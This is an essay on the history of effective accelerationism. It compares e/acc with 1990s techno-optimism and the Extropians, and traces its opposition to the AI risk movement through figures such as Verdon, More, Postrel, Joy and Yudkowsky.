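# What is new in effective accelerationism: its opposition to an organized AI risk movement, and the case that it is 1990s techno-optimism renamed

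## What effective accelerationism is and what would make it new

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and wants people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as they can. Its followers think technological growth can solve problems as large as poverty and war. They trust markets more than governments to steer that growth, and they oppose efforts to slow AI down. They use "doomers" as a derogatory term for people who expect an AI catastrophe and "decels", short for decelerationists, for people who want to slow technology.

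Silicon Valley had plenty of technology enthusiasts before 2022, and some people think the movement adds little to what came before. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, wrote in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc is a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old impulses. Giulio Prisco, who likes the movement, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that it is really about what people used to discuss on the mailing lists of the Extropians, a group of futurists active in the 1990s. This view, the rebranding claim, is that e/acc is an older ideology with a new name.

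### Founders, beliefs and followers

The best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian theoretical physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and posted on Twitter as "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos. Verdon and a few other pseudonymous users, including one who goes by Bayeslord, got to know each other late at night on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. Bayeslord remembers audiences of five or ten people, maybe twenty. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of a conversation, Verdon recalled that the group bonded by "ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety" and picked a name that would troll them. He announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022. *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023, against his wishes.

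In July 2022 Verdon and Bayeslord wrote the doctrine down in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter under a steady supply of energy can settle into structures shaped by how it has absorbed and dissipated that energy. They take this much further than England did. They argue that the universe favours whatever captures and uses up more energy, and that this explains life, then intelligence, then companies and markets, so capitalism itself counts as a form of intelligence. For them, following this "will of the universe" means helping civilization grow and spread to the stars, possibly in a form that is no longer human, since e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

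Verdon and Bayeslord base their politics on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they apply to whole economies. According to the theorem, a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Verdon and Bayeslord argue that regulation slows improvement by making companies and products more alike, and that governments would do better to leave people free to experiment.

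This view gives accelerationists little reason to fear AI. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes both e/acc and its opponents, notes that Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) at zero or close to it. If a dangerous AGI did appear, most accelerationists would count on many competing AGIs to hold it in check. They don't reject all safety work. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic account in The New Atlantis from early 2024, quotes Bayeslord defending alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as valuable "reliability engineering". Bayeslord objects to people who would use fear of AI to gain control over it.

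Several well-known technologists took up the label. Asparouhova names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Some followers put "e/acc" in their Twitter names.

It is unclear how much of the doctrine a follower has to believe. When Andreessen talked with the founders in early 2023, he wasn't sure that he was a "full effective accelerationist". He described his view that the economy had stagnated since the 1970s and needed much faster growth, and asked whether that was e/acc. Verdon answered, "Nailed it," although Andreessen's description included no thermodynamics. According to *What is up with e/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most followers are apolitical people who like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better, while Verdon and some others look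 forward to AI as humanity's successor. The difference affects the rebranding claim, because the movement looks very much like its predecessors if believing in faster growth is enough to belong. It looks more original, but also much smaller, if followers have to accept the physics.

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a process that drives itself forward until machines surpass humanity. In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams developed a left-wing version, in which capitalism's own technology would carry society beyond capitalism. Verdon and Bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Land has expressed support for e/acc. But one accelerationist from the older tradition, in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), mocked e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism"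 after Tan had described it as nonpartisan and, at its core, technological optimism.

### The optimism of the 1990s

Techno-optimism is the belief that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and should meet few restraints. *The Californian Ideology*, by the critics Barbrook and Cameron (1995), is the best-known description of its Silicon Valley form, a mixture of hippie counterculture, free-market economics and faith that computers and networks would set individuals free. It appealed to engineers, programmers and other skilled workers, whom Barbrook and Cameron called the "virtual class" and whose monthly bible, they said, was *Wired* magazine. Its free-market adherents believed that governments should leave entrepreneurs alone because interfering with technology and markets defies laws of nature. Barbrook and Cameron report that *Wired*'s executive editor thought the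 invisible hand of the market and Darwinian evolution were the same thing. They argued that this view ignored history, since public money had paid for much of the early computer industry and almost all of the early internet.

The Extropians were a smaller and stranger group. Max More, born Max O'Connor, founded the journal *Extropy* with another graduate student, T.O. Morrow. They chose the word as the opposite of entropy, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, and extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. Extropianism is a kind of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. More wanted unlimited lifespans, expansion into space and the free market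 as a model for social order. The Observer (1995) described with some amusement the group's handshake and its greeting, "Upward and Outward!" *Extropy* had only several thousand subscribers, but *The Extropian Creed* connects the movement with much more influential people, such as the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. Verdon evidently knows this history, since he named an AI company Extropic.

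### The AI risk movement

The AI risk movement consists of the organizations, funders, researchers and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and work to prevent it. Many of them came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In Torres's account of how the two became linked, EA dealt only with global poverty when it formed around 2009. Some of its leading figures then reasoned that if humanity survives and settles space, most of the people who will ever live will live in the far future. If so, it is hard to do more good than by reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. This reasoning is called longtermism. These figures came to see AGI as one of the largest sources of existential risk.

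Worry about AI is older than EA. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed AI up, and the institute turned to the dangers around 2005. Effective altruists brought money, staff and a habit of building institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions joined several communities into one field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers organization with roots in EA, lists student groups, shared offices, podcasts and grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Someone can find the cause at university, train for it, get a grant and take a job in it without leaving this network.

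E/acc's followers often inaccurately use "EA" as a name for everyone who wants to slow AI down. Many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI. Meanwhile, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Some critics of the industry belong to neither group. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on AI's existing harms, called e/acc's founders "absolutely bonkers" but does not share the longtermists' fears. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing factions instead of two sides. But the two-sided picture has lasted. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that accelerationists around Andreessen, Tan and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks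 see themselves as fighting a well-financed doomsday "cult".

### Four candidates and three questions

e/acc might be new in having an organized opponent. In 1995 Barbrook and Cameron could see "no obvious rivals" to the Californian ideology, whereas Asparouhova found that e/acc's supporters knew what they opposed but were not entirely sure what they wanted. Its cosmology might also be new. Verdon and Bayeslord draw on thermodynamics to try to turn a preference for growth into something like a law of nature.

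E/acc also organized differently from More, who had a journal, an institute and the title of president. Its members used pseudonyms, jokes and memes. Verdon called e/acc "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", and Bayeslord thought that publishing principles without long essays to defend them had left critics less to attack. The investor Joe Lonsdale also attributes the movement's popularity to viral memes, but insists that there is a coherent framework behind them.

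The remaining candidate for what makes e/acc new is the technology itself. When More listed the advances that would transform human life, he put artificial intelligence in the same sentence as migration off the planet. By the time e/acc reached a wide audience in 2023, the public could already use AI through ChatGPT.

"New" can mean several things, so it helps to ask three questions about each idea that might be new. Was it absent from the older texts? Does it depend on something that did not exist before? Does it change what the movement argues or does? Reading More or Barbrook and Cameron can go a long way towards answering the first question, but an idea may be missing from the texts of the 1990s only because nobody happened to write it down. The second question can identify such cases. The third can identify doctrines that are original but leave their believers wanting the same things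 as before.

The answers can differ even for a single argument. In 1996 More rejected "central control by self-proclaimed experts". He wrote that no group of experts could understand an economy, and that market prices carry more information than any organization could gather. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued much the same half a century earlier. More was attacking the state, and in the same document he accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of imagining catastrophes. In 2022 Verdon and Bayeslord argued that civilization is too complex and chaotic for anyone to control from the top, and that officials who try must rely on crude models of it. They directed this argument at government regulators, but also at the "anti-AGI factions of EA".

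So the argument appeared in the older texts. Its reasoning doesn't depend on anything recent, though one of its targets, effective altruism, emerged more than a decade after More wrote.

There is a good case that the new target changes the argument, though this is less obvious. Max More could answer the environmentalists by saying that when a resource runs short, its price rises, which warns people of their mistakes and leads them to conserve it or find a substitute. People who fear extinction from AI deny that this correction would happen, because an AI could escape control without any price rising first, and nobody would be left to adjust afterwards. To answer them, an accelerationist has to show not only that experts know little and markets draw on a great deal of knowledge, but also that the catastrophe is very unlikely or that rival AIs would contain it. Torres finds both of these further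 claims among the accelerationists, while More's case against the experts of 1996 needed neither. Comparing only what the texts say about central control would miss this difference, because the sentences of 1996 and 2022 are nearly interchangeable on that subject.

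## Whom technology optimists opposed in the 1990s and early 2000s

Barbrook and Cameron saw no obvious rivals to the Californian ideology in 1995, but its believers named many opponents in print and coined insults for them. In 2001, some of these believers started an organization to fight back. Technology optimists therefore had opponents before e/acc, so e/acc's opponent is new only if it differs in kind from the earlier ones.

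### Regulators and the industrial past

In August 1994 the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, released *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*, a manifesto by the technology commentator Esther Dyson, the writer George Gilder, the former White House science adviser George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler. The manifesto divided economic history into three waves. In its account, wealth had come first from land and farm labor, then from machines and big industry, and would now come from knowledge.

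Technology optimists in the 1990s thought the knowledge economy had already begun and that people attached to the industrial one were holding it back. They counted among these people "command-and-control regulators", elected officials, traditional interest groups, some broadcasters and newspapers, and even "philosophers mired in materialism". They objected to federal limits on what cable television companies could charge, and to tax rules that made firms write off equipment over as long as 30 years, though computers lost their value much faster. They also objected to a 1993 infrastructure bill that contained more than $100 billion for steel and cement and $1 billion for electronic networks. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), John Perry Barlow similarly told the governments of the industrial world to leave the internet alone.

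Dyson and colleagues described their opponents as frightened and defensive but didn't credit them with any particular forecast of disaster, so they needed only to argue that competition and private ownership would work better than regulation. They also thought the new civilization was coming anyway and the battle was over the transition, so their opponents could only delay it. They saw their own side as the disorganized one. A mass movement for cyberspace was "still hard to see", they wrote, because its potential members prized their differences.

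### A bet on the collapse of civilization

Kirkpatrick Sale, an environmentalist writer, called himself a neo-Luddite, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He predicted that industrial civilization would collapse because its scale and speed destroyed the living systems it depended on.

Kevin Kelly interviewed Sale for *Wired* in 1995 and did not try to seem neutral. In *2020* (CounterPunch, 2019), Sale recalled that Kelly challenged him to say exactly how modern technology would bring civilization down, and when. Sale had never thought about the date, and he "blurted out" 2020, a number familiar from eye tests.

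In *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, Kelly (2021) describes his bet with Sale, who had predicted three disasters: a slump many times worse than the Depression that would make currencies worthless, a rebellion of the poor against the rich both within and between countries, and environmental catastrophes that would make places as large as Australia unlivable. Kelly bet $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of all three.

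William Patrick, who had edited books by both Kelly and Sale, held their checks and ruled on the bet on December 31, 2020. He decided for Sale on the environment, after a year of fires, floods and record heat, and for Kelly on the economy, since the dollar was sound and the stock market had just reached a record. He called war between rich and poor a toss-up with "an edge to Kirk" (Sale). Kelly won because the bet required all three disasters at once, though Patrick called it "a squeaker". Kelly then offered to bet $2,000 on the next 25 years, but Sale didn't take the bet.

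In his defense, Kelly argued that Sale had seen the problems clearly enough but had misjudged people's ability to solve them. His main example was the Covid-19 pandemic, when billions of people changed their behavior within months and scientists had vaccines within a year. This is a good answer to Sale, because people would have survived his three disasters and could have responded to them and settled the bet, whereas someone who bet that AI would kill everyone could never collect.

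### Dynamists and stasists

Three years later, Sale was one of many villains in *The Future & Its Enemies* (Postrel, 1998). Virginia Postrel, then the editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the important political division was no longer between left and right but between what she called dynamists and stasists. Dynamists accept a future that nobody designs, which emerges by trial and error from science, markets and art. Stasists want someone to decide in advance how things will turn out.

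Her opening example was an early 1995 episode of the television debate show *Crossfire*. The guests included Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against new technologies whom the producers had seated on the left. Pat Buchanan, the conservative host, was supposed to argue with him, but to Rifkin's alarm, the two agreed that the high-tech economy was cruelly destroying jobs.

Postrel divided stasists into reactionaries, who value stability, and technocrats, who value control. Her reactionaries included Sale, who had proposed towns of five to ten thousand people that traded with nobody, and the Unabomber, who had complained that technology left modern society with no stable framework. She classed the historian Arthur Schlesinger as a technocrat because he worried that governments could no longer manage global markets. She even saw technocracy in President Clinton's promise to build a "bridge to the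 twenty-first century", since a bridge runs from one known point to another and anyone who steps off it is doomed.

Verdon later rejected the left-right divide in much the same way. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying, "The previous culture war was between left and right," and adding that now "acceleration is the only option". In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right. Postrel had made a similar argument a quarter of a century earlier, so the claim that e/acc is 1990s techno-optimism renamed looks strong on this point.

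Postrel's enemy was much more diffuse than Verdon's. The stasists were a category she had invented, not an organization people could join, and they included Clinton, Buchanan, the Sierra Club's president and the younger Newt Gingrich. Some of them formed alliances over particular laws, and in 1997 one such coalition defeated a bill to extend the president's authority to negotiate trade agreements. But Postrel thought that few Americans wanted the full reactionary program, and that technocrats had kept their power while losing their intellectual energy.

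She also listed things that people had campaigned to ban or control. The list included breast implants, mobile phones, juice boxes, genetic engineering, data encryption and large bookshops, but not artificial intelligence.

### The Extropians' rude words

The Extropians opposed death above all. They called accepting it "deathism", and More wrote in 1995 that it was absurd to meekly accept natural limits on the human lifespan. They disliked the state nearly as much. T.O. Morrow went further and coined "arch-anarchy" for the view that people should try to escape all limits on their freedom, including the laws of nature.

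Max More first compiled a glossary in the early 1990s, mostly from the pages of *Extropy*, and later posted an updated version to the Extropians' mailing list (More 2001). It defines a "neophobe" as someone who fears change and wants to stop technological and social progress, a "neg" as someone who moans and whines, and a "Rif" as someone who supports Jeremy Rifkin's crusade against genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules). "Disasterbation", which David Krieger coined in 1993, means idly fantasizing about catastrophes without considering how likely they are or how to prevent them.

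"Doomer" and "decel" serve the same purpose as these words but are less inventive. But the definition of "disasterbation" excludes people who work out how likely a catastrophe is and look for ways to prevent it. This exception became important later, because AI risk researchers say this is what they do.

### Bill Joy's essay and the replies

In April 2000 *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was himself a technologist, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, and had helped to develop the Java programming language. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported the essay's central warning, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

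Joy thought these dangers differed from nuclear weapons in two ways. Only a state has the money and facilities to build a nuclear bomb, but a small group or a single person might be able to engineer a virus with cheap equipment. And while a bomb explodes once, an engineered organism, a microscopic machine or a robot might keep copying itself, and someone who started this deliberately or by accident could be unable to stop it. Joy wrote that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He wanted "relinquishment", meaning that researchers would give up work on the most dangerous self-replicating technologies, and he hoped that scientists of good conscience would refuse to do such work.

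The argument's publication in *Wired* mattered almost as much as the argument itself. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) wrote that the magazine had been "an enjoyable cheerleader" for the digital elite for most of a decade. They thought its turn to warning marked an important moment.

In October 2000, Ray Kurzweil, a futurist with ties to the Extropians, replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He rejected relinquishment because he considered the technologies inevitable, and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He therefore accepted that there were risks to manage, but disagreed with Joy about the remedy.

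John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people and organizations use technology, thought Joy and the optimists made the same mistake. Both predicted the future from what a technology could do in principle, as if society would have no influence on the outcome. Brown and Duguid cited R.M. Langer, a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat homes, power cars, and abolish social classes and nations. They also noted that experts in 1974 still expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, when the country ended up with about 100.

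Brown and Duguid also thought Joy had missed forces that could slow technology down. Biotechnology had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then European campaigners obstructed it with lawsuits and regulation, Indian protesters attacked companies that sold engineered seeds, and consumers turned against modified food. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, while dealing with contaminated crops cost hundreds of millions. Brown and Duguid also pointed out that anything that copies itself needs materials and a suitable environment, and that society could use these needs to limit it.

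The corn example is the most convincing part of Brown and Duguid's reply, because it shows people redirecting a technology that experts had thought unstoppable. The weakest part is about computers, where they joked that the world was still waiting for natural language processing and strong AI, which were always just around the next corner. Computers can now handle ordinary language, so earlier failed forecasts were a poor guide in this case.

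Their reply was also of little use to the more militant optimists. It reassured readers by pointing to protesters, regulators and wary consumers, who could slow technology down. The Extropians hoped to defeat these people, so they couldn't consistently cite them as a reason not to worry.

### The Extropians organize

By the time of Kurzweil's reply, some Extropians believed they were losing. They were especially worried about the Turning Point Project, which had bought advertisements in the *New York Times* against genetic engineering, industrial agriculture, economic globalization and what it called "megatechnology". According to *Taking a stand on technology*, the project was a coalition of about 80 nonprofit groups and had help from a nonprofit advertising agency.

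Greg Burch, a Houston lawyer and vice president of More's Extropy Institute, looked into the people behind the project and found many links to Rifkin. In a thread titled "Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again", Burch (2000) told the mailing list that the opponents of science and reason were "much better organized" than their defenders and had a more unified ideology. He warned that a backlash could delay the advances that Extropians had come to see as inevitable. He thought Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were "preaching to the choir" while Joy and Rifkin were reaching the wider public.

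Burch had grounds to think the other side was coordinating. Reason's *Rebels Against the Future* reported on a 2001 teach-in where nearly every speaker wanted environmental and social justice groups to join in a common program to control or halt the new technologies. Rifkin called for a strict global moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms. Another speaker, Rich Hayes, wanted immediate worldwide bans on reproductive cloning and on genetic changes that children would inherit.

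The Extropians responded in June 2001 at their conference in San Jose. Angelica (2001), in *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites*, reported the launch of the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, led by the artist Natasha Vita-More. It planned to take on opponents including Joy, Rifkin's foundation, Greenpeace and the Green Party. The audience applauded when one member, Robert Bradbury, said that people who opposed these technologies had "the blood of billions" on their hands because they were delaying treatments that could save lives.

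People at the conference disagreed about how to deal with their opponents. Burch thought direct conflict was unavoidable because Extropian ideas of individual freedom were incompatible with the limits that religious conservatives and progressives wanted. Vita-More told Angelica that many of the opponents' concerns were "valid to a degree" and that she wanted open debate. She had talked to key figures at Greenpeace, the Green Party and Rifkin's foundation while preparing her speech (Vita-More 2001). A psychiatrist at the conference advised the critics to get therapy.

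In February 2004 the Extropy Institute (2004) held a two-week online summit against *Beyond Therapy*, a report on human enhancement by President George W. Bush's bioethics council. Max More's proactionary principle, a defense of the freedom to innovate, came out of this summit. In *Caution and the Way Forward*, More (2004) attributed the fears of the bioethicist Leon Kass, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the more extreme advocates of precaution to "a deep metaphysical and existential anxiety".

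By 2001, technology optimists had an organized opponent, in the sense of a coalition with some money, a shared program and demands for bans. They complained that it was better organized than they were, as e/acc's followers would later complain about effective altruism. The case that e/acc is new therefore has to rest on something more specific than having an organized opponent.

### How the AI risk movement grew out of the same circle

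In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute was still trying to speed up AI, and it wasn't among the opponents that Pro-Act named. Several people who later shaped the AI risk movement were then the Extropians' friends and collaborators.

One of them was Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who became one of the best-known writers on existential risk. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) set out a common position for people who wanted to overcome aging and other human limits. Bostrom, More, Morrow and Vita-More were among its 22 authors. In the same year, More published a new version of the Extropian principles and thanked "Nicholas Bostrom", among others, for comments on the drafts. In a survey of transhumanist ideas, Bostrom listed the possibility of superintelligent machines alongside space colonization and longer healthy lives.

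In that version of the principles, More dropped the earlier attack on "apocalyptic environmentalism" and added that Extropians wanted "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", though without stifling progress. There is no evidence that Bostrom suggested either change, but the passage shows that an Extropian in 1998 could be concerned about powerful technologies.

The economist Robin Hanson also connects the Extropians to the AI risk movement. The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) put him first among the thinkers in the Extropians' magazine, for ideas such as a market in which people would bet on scientific questions. In 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky started the blog Overcoming Bias. According to The New Atlantis, it was the predecessor of LessWrong, the forum where people worried about AI later gathered.

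Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' discussions before founding the Singularity Institute, MIRI's original name. The "singularity" was a popular idea in these circles. More's glossary credits the term to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and defines it as a point at which AI and other technologies speed up development so much that nobody can reliably conceive of what comes after. Most Extropians found this thrilling, but it also meant that nobody could be sure the outcome would be good. A person could accept everything the Extropians believed about the power of future AI and still come to fear it, as happened at Yudkowsky's institute within a few years.

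This ancestry separates the AI risk movement from the opponents on Pro-Act's list. Sale disliked industrial civilization altogether and Rifkin wanted to keep whole technologies out of use, so an optimist could answer them by describing the diseases technology would cure and the people it would feed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky already believed in those benefits and had helped popularize them, so praising progress in general did not answer their fears.

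The premises behind e/acc are old, but its argument with its opponents had barely started when the Extropians wrote their principles. Max More had no reason to answer an AI risk movement in 1998, when the people who would later build it were commenting on his drafts. A defender of the rebranding claim can use the same history to support the opposite conclusion. If e/acc and its opponents both descend from a few hundred people on a mailing list, their quarrel may look like a dispute within one community that the press has mistaken for a new movement.

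### What the earlier opponents lacked

The opponents of 2001 could pay for advertisements in the *New York Times*. They spent their money on persuading the public, and few of them could have built the technologies they criticized. Sale was a writer. Andrew Kimbrell was a lawyer who had spent eight years as policy director of Rifkin's foundation, and another member of the Extropians' mailing list had connected him with the Turning Point Project. They had nothing like the later movement's salaried researchers, many of whom could work at an AI company.

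Joy, who had the technical knowledge and a senior position at Sun Microsystems, a major computer company, does not fit the pattern The New Atlantis describes, in which technologists usually defend an invention while outsiders fear it. Programmers in the 1990s, for example, fought for the right to send encryption software abroad when the American government treated it as a munition. The New Atlantis presents the worry of AI's own developers as a break with this pattern, but Joy had already broken it in 2000. He was one man on what Kurzweil called "a personal mission", with no institute and no grants to offer. Because Sun made computers and software, he was also asking for restraint mainly from researchers in other fields.

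For years, the early AI risk researchers had organizations but very little influence over the companies developing AI. Wealthy technologists gave them some support, which The New Atlantis compares to a financier's support for the arts. The movement didn't have money, technical staff and allies inside the leading AI companies at the same time until later.

AI was also a minor subject in most of the earlier disputes. Joy discussed intelligent robots as one of three dangers, and Sale did not include AI among the three disasters he bet on. Pro-Act's founders expected resistance to AI as well as to biotechnology, and Vita-More hoped that people in 2030 would look back on "true artificial intelligence" as one of the achievements of the age. But the disputes the Extropians entered in 2001 and 2004 were about cloning, stem cells and longer lives.

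## The first e/acc texts and online organization, 2022

By 2022 the AI risk movement had salaried researchers, grants and online forums, which the Extropians' opponents had lacked. That year e/acc's founders made the AI risk movement their opponent. They took the word "effective" in their movement's name from effective altruism.

### A joke about effective altruism

The earliest known e/acc text is a newsletter post that four people, including Verdon and Bayeslord, published under pseudonyms in May 2022. In his announcement tweet the same month, Verdon called the movement a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis reports that he later admitted the tweet was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation.

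Verdon thought someone called Zesty came up with the name, which the group used to troll effective altruists. Zesty had stopped posting by the time of *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, the early 2023 conversation with Andreessen.

Later in the conversation, Verdon also gave the name a serious meaning. He told listeners to work where they could do the most for the "techno-capital machine", his term for technology and markets driving each other forward, and said this was why he called it *effective* accelerationism. Effective altruists give similar career advice, but their goal is to do the most good.

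The founders disagreed with effective altruists about charity as well as AI. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, called charitable donations "a waste" because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. He recommended investing in start-ups instead. Bayeslord saw effective altruism as a kind of "protestant guilt" that made technologists feel they had to make up for existing.

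Most of the opponents the Extropians named were outside the technology industry, whereas Verdon worried about losing engineers to his opponents. He complained that talented friends had become depressed about the future from reading too much LessWrong. The joke has also lasted, and RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) still introduces e/acc as a "rejoinder to effective altruism".

### The opponents in the July 2022 text

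*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* mentions effective altruists only once in roughly 1,180 words, in a remark about the "anti-AGI factions of EA", although the name "effective accelerationism" echoes theirs. Verdon and Bayeslord explain the abbreviation "EA" in a footnote, so they evidently didn't expect every reader to know it.

They spent most of the text on physics and on their case against central control, which was aimed at anyone who tries to run a complicated society from the top. They thought officials would fail even with a "CCP-style panopticon" (total surveillance of the kind they associated with the Chinese Communist Party), because information would lose accuracy on its way up and corruption at the top would damage the whole system. Dyson and her co-authors would probably have agreed with most of this in 1994.

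Verdon and Bayeslord use the last sixth of the text, about 200 words, to answer "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". They predict that higher forms of intelligence will spread because they are better at finding and using resources. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" AIs, which would be intelligent but not conscious, because conscious minds would outcompete them. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes around the earth, and argue that humans would never have appeared if earlier species had feared their successors. They warn that trying to keep civilization as it is would end in "catastrophic failure".

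This is a weak reply to the AI risk movement, whose researchers fear that a very capable AI could pursue goals its makers never intended and that people could lose control of it. Someone with this fear can accept that greater intelligence tends to win, since that is what makes the danger serious. The points about zombies and the human form concern whether it would be bad for machines to succeed people, and don't show that the people alive at the time would be safe. The warning against a static civilization also doesn't apply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had hoped for decades that technology would transform human life.

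Verdon and Bayeslord published this text four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The founders had thus chosen the AI risk movement as their opponent before most people had used an AI chatbot, and before the movement made its best-known demand. That demand came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the development of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Because e/acc became widely known in the same year, it is easy to mistake it for a backlash against the letter.

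Bayeslord traced e/acc partly to a 2019 paper in which Bostrom asked what it would take for civilization to survive if some future invention made it easy to destroy. Bayeslord, who admitted to "super paraphrasing", summarized Bostrom's answer as a world government with predictive policing and a global panopticon. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," Bayeslord said. Such controls came to seem more realistic to Bayeslord because of the Covid-19 pandemic and the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud.

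This is the best evidence that the AI risk movement influenced e/acc from the beginning. The founders' argument against central control was old, but they had a particular philosopher and a particular donor in mind when they made it. But Bayeslord was speaking a few months after Bankman-Fried's downfall and may have overstated Bankman-Fried's role. The word "panopticon" is stronger evidence than Bayeslord's account because it was already in the July 2022 text.

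### Engineers who wanted to be heroes

E/acc also grew out of frustration at work. Many of the people in the late-night audio rooms worked for large technology companies that they thought lacked ambition, and they used pseudonyms partly so they could complain without getting into trouble. Verdon said e/acc started when talented engineers felt "crushed by top-down bureaucracy", and he told listeners they could quit and build a company.

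He had done this himself. According to The New Atlantis, he left his job after three years because the lifestyle disgusted him, sold his car and moved back in with his parents. He then took out a personal loan and bought $100,000 worth of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, for workstations at home.

Verdon thought many engineers had learned to hate themselves for working on powerful technology. "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes," he remembered thinking. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that pessimism about technology was spreading in late 2021 and early 2022 because social media algorithms amplified it. He believed people who expect a bad future make one more likely, so he set out to "engineer a movement of viral optimism".

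Verdon saw managers and AI safety researchers as part of the same problem. He talked about "hall monitors" who wanted to control what others did, and he counted effective altruists among them. An engineer tired of asking permission at work could therefore join the opposition to AI safety without having studied any of its arguments.

This part of e/acc would have appealed to Barbrook and Cameron's virtual class, but *Wired* was already treating such people as heroes in 1995. Verdon thought they needed an ideology to feel like heroes again, after the public had spent years blaming technology companies for various social harms.

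### Profile tags, insults and a party

Anyone could join e/acc by typing the term in a profile or post. The Irish Times (2023) reported in September 2023 that "e/acc" had begun to appear in Twitter profiles. That November, during a crisis over OpenAI's leadership, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" as a battle cry (Fortune, 2023). The movement had no membership list, and nobody could expel a member or adopt a program on everyone's behalf.

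Bayeslord said the founders published bare principles because they were too busy to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals". Bayeslord thought the label spread quickly because many people already held these beliefs but had no name for them. Blaze Media describes accelerationism in general as a "memetic ideology", one that mainly produces new versions of an idea and does little to coordinate action.

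Followers also met in person. In *The Automation Race*, Roose described a party in San Francisco in November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI held a developer event nearby. Hundreds of AI enthusiasts, mostly young men, filled a three-story nightclub with a big "Accelerate" banner on the wall. The musician Grimes was the DJ.

Eight months earlier, Grimes had told the founders in a Twitter Space to be more careful about how they expressed themselves. "You are freaking people out," she said, warning that people at nonprofits were panicking and campaigning for government regulation. If she was right, e/acc's jokes were helping to cause the regulation its founders feared. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in a later Fortune article (2023), similarly thought that treating so much of society with "withering contempt" would turn people against growth.

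Verdon knew that his tone was exaggerated. Studio Dirt quotes him describing himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and explaining that the intensity of Beff Jezos "is what gets algorithmically amplified". He had complained that algorithms spread pessimism, but he also used them to promote e/acc.

The insults also made it harder to tell what e/acc's followers wanted. "Decel" could mean a regulator, a cautious manager, a campaigner for a pause or a researcher who studied how to make AI reliable. Bayeslord, who approved of such research, grew tired of the confusion and demanded that people stop tweeting that e/acc opposed work on alignment. Bayeslord thought "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" should lose.

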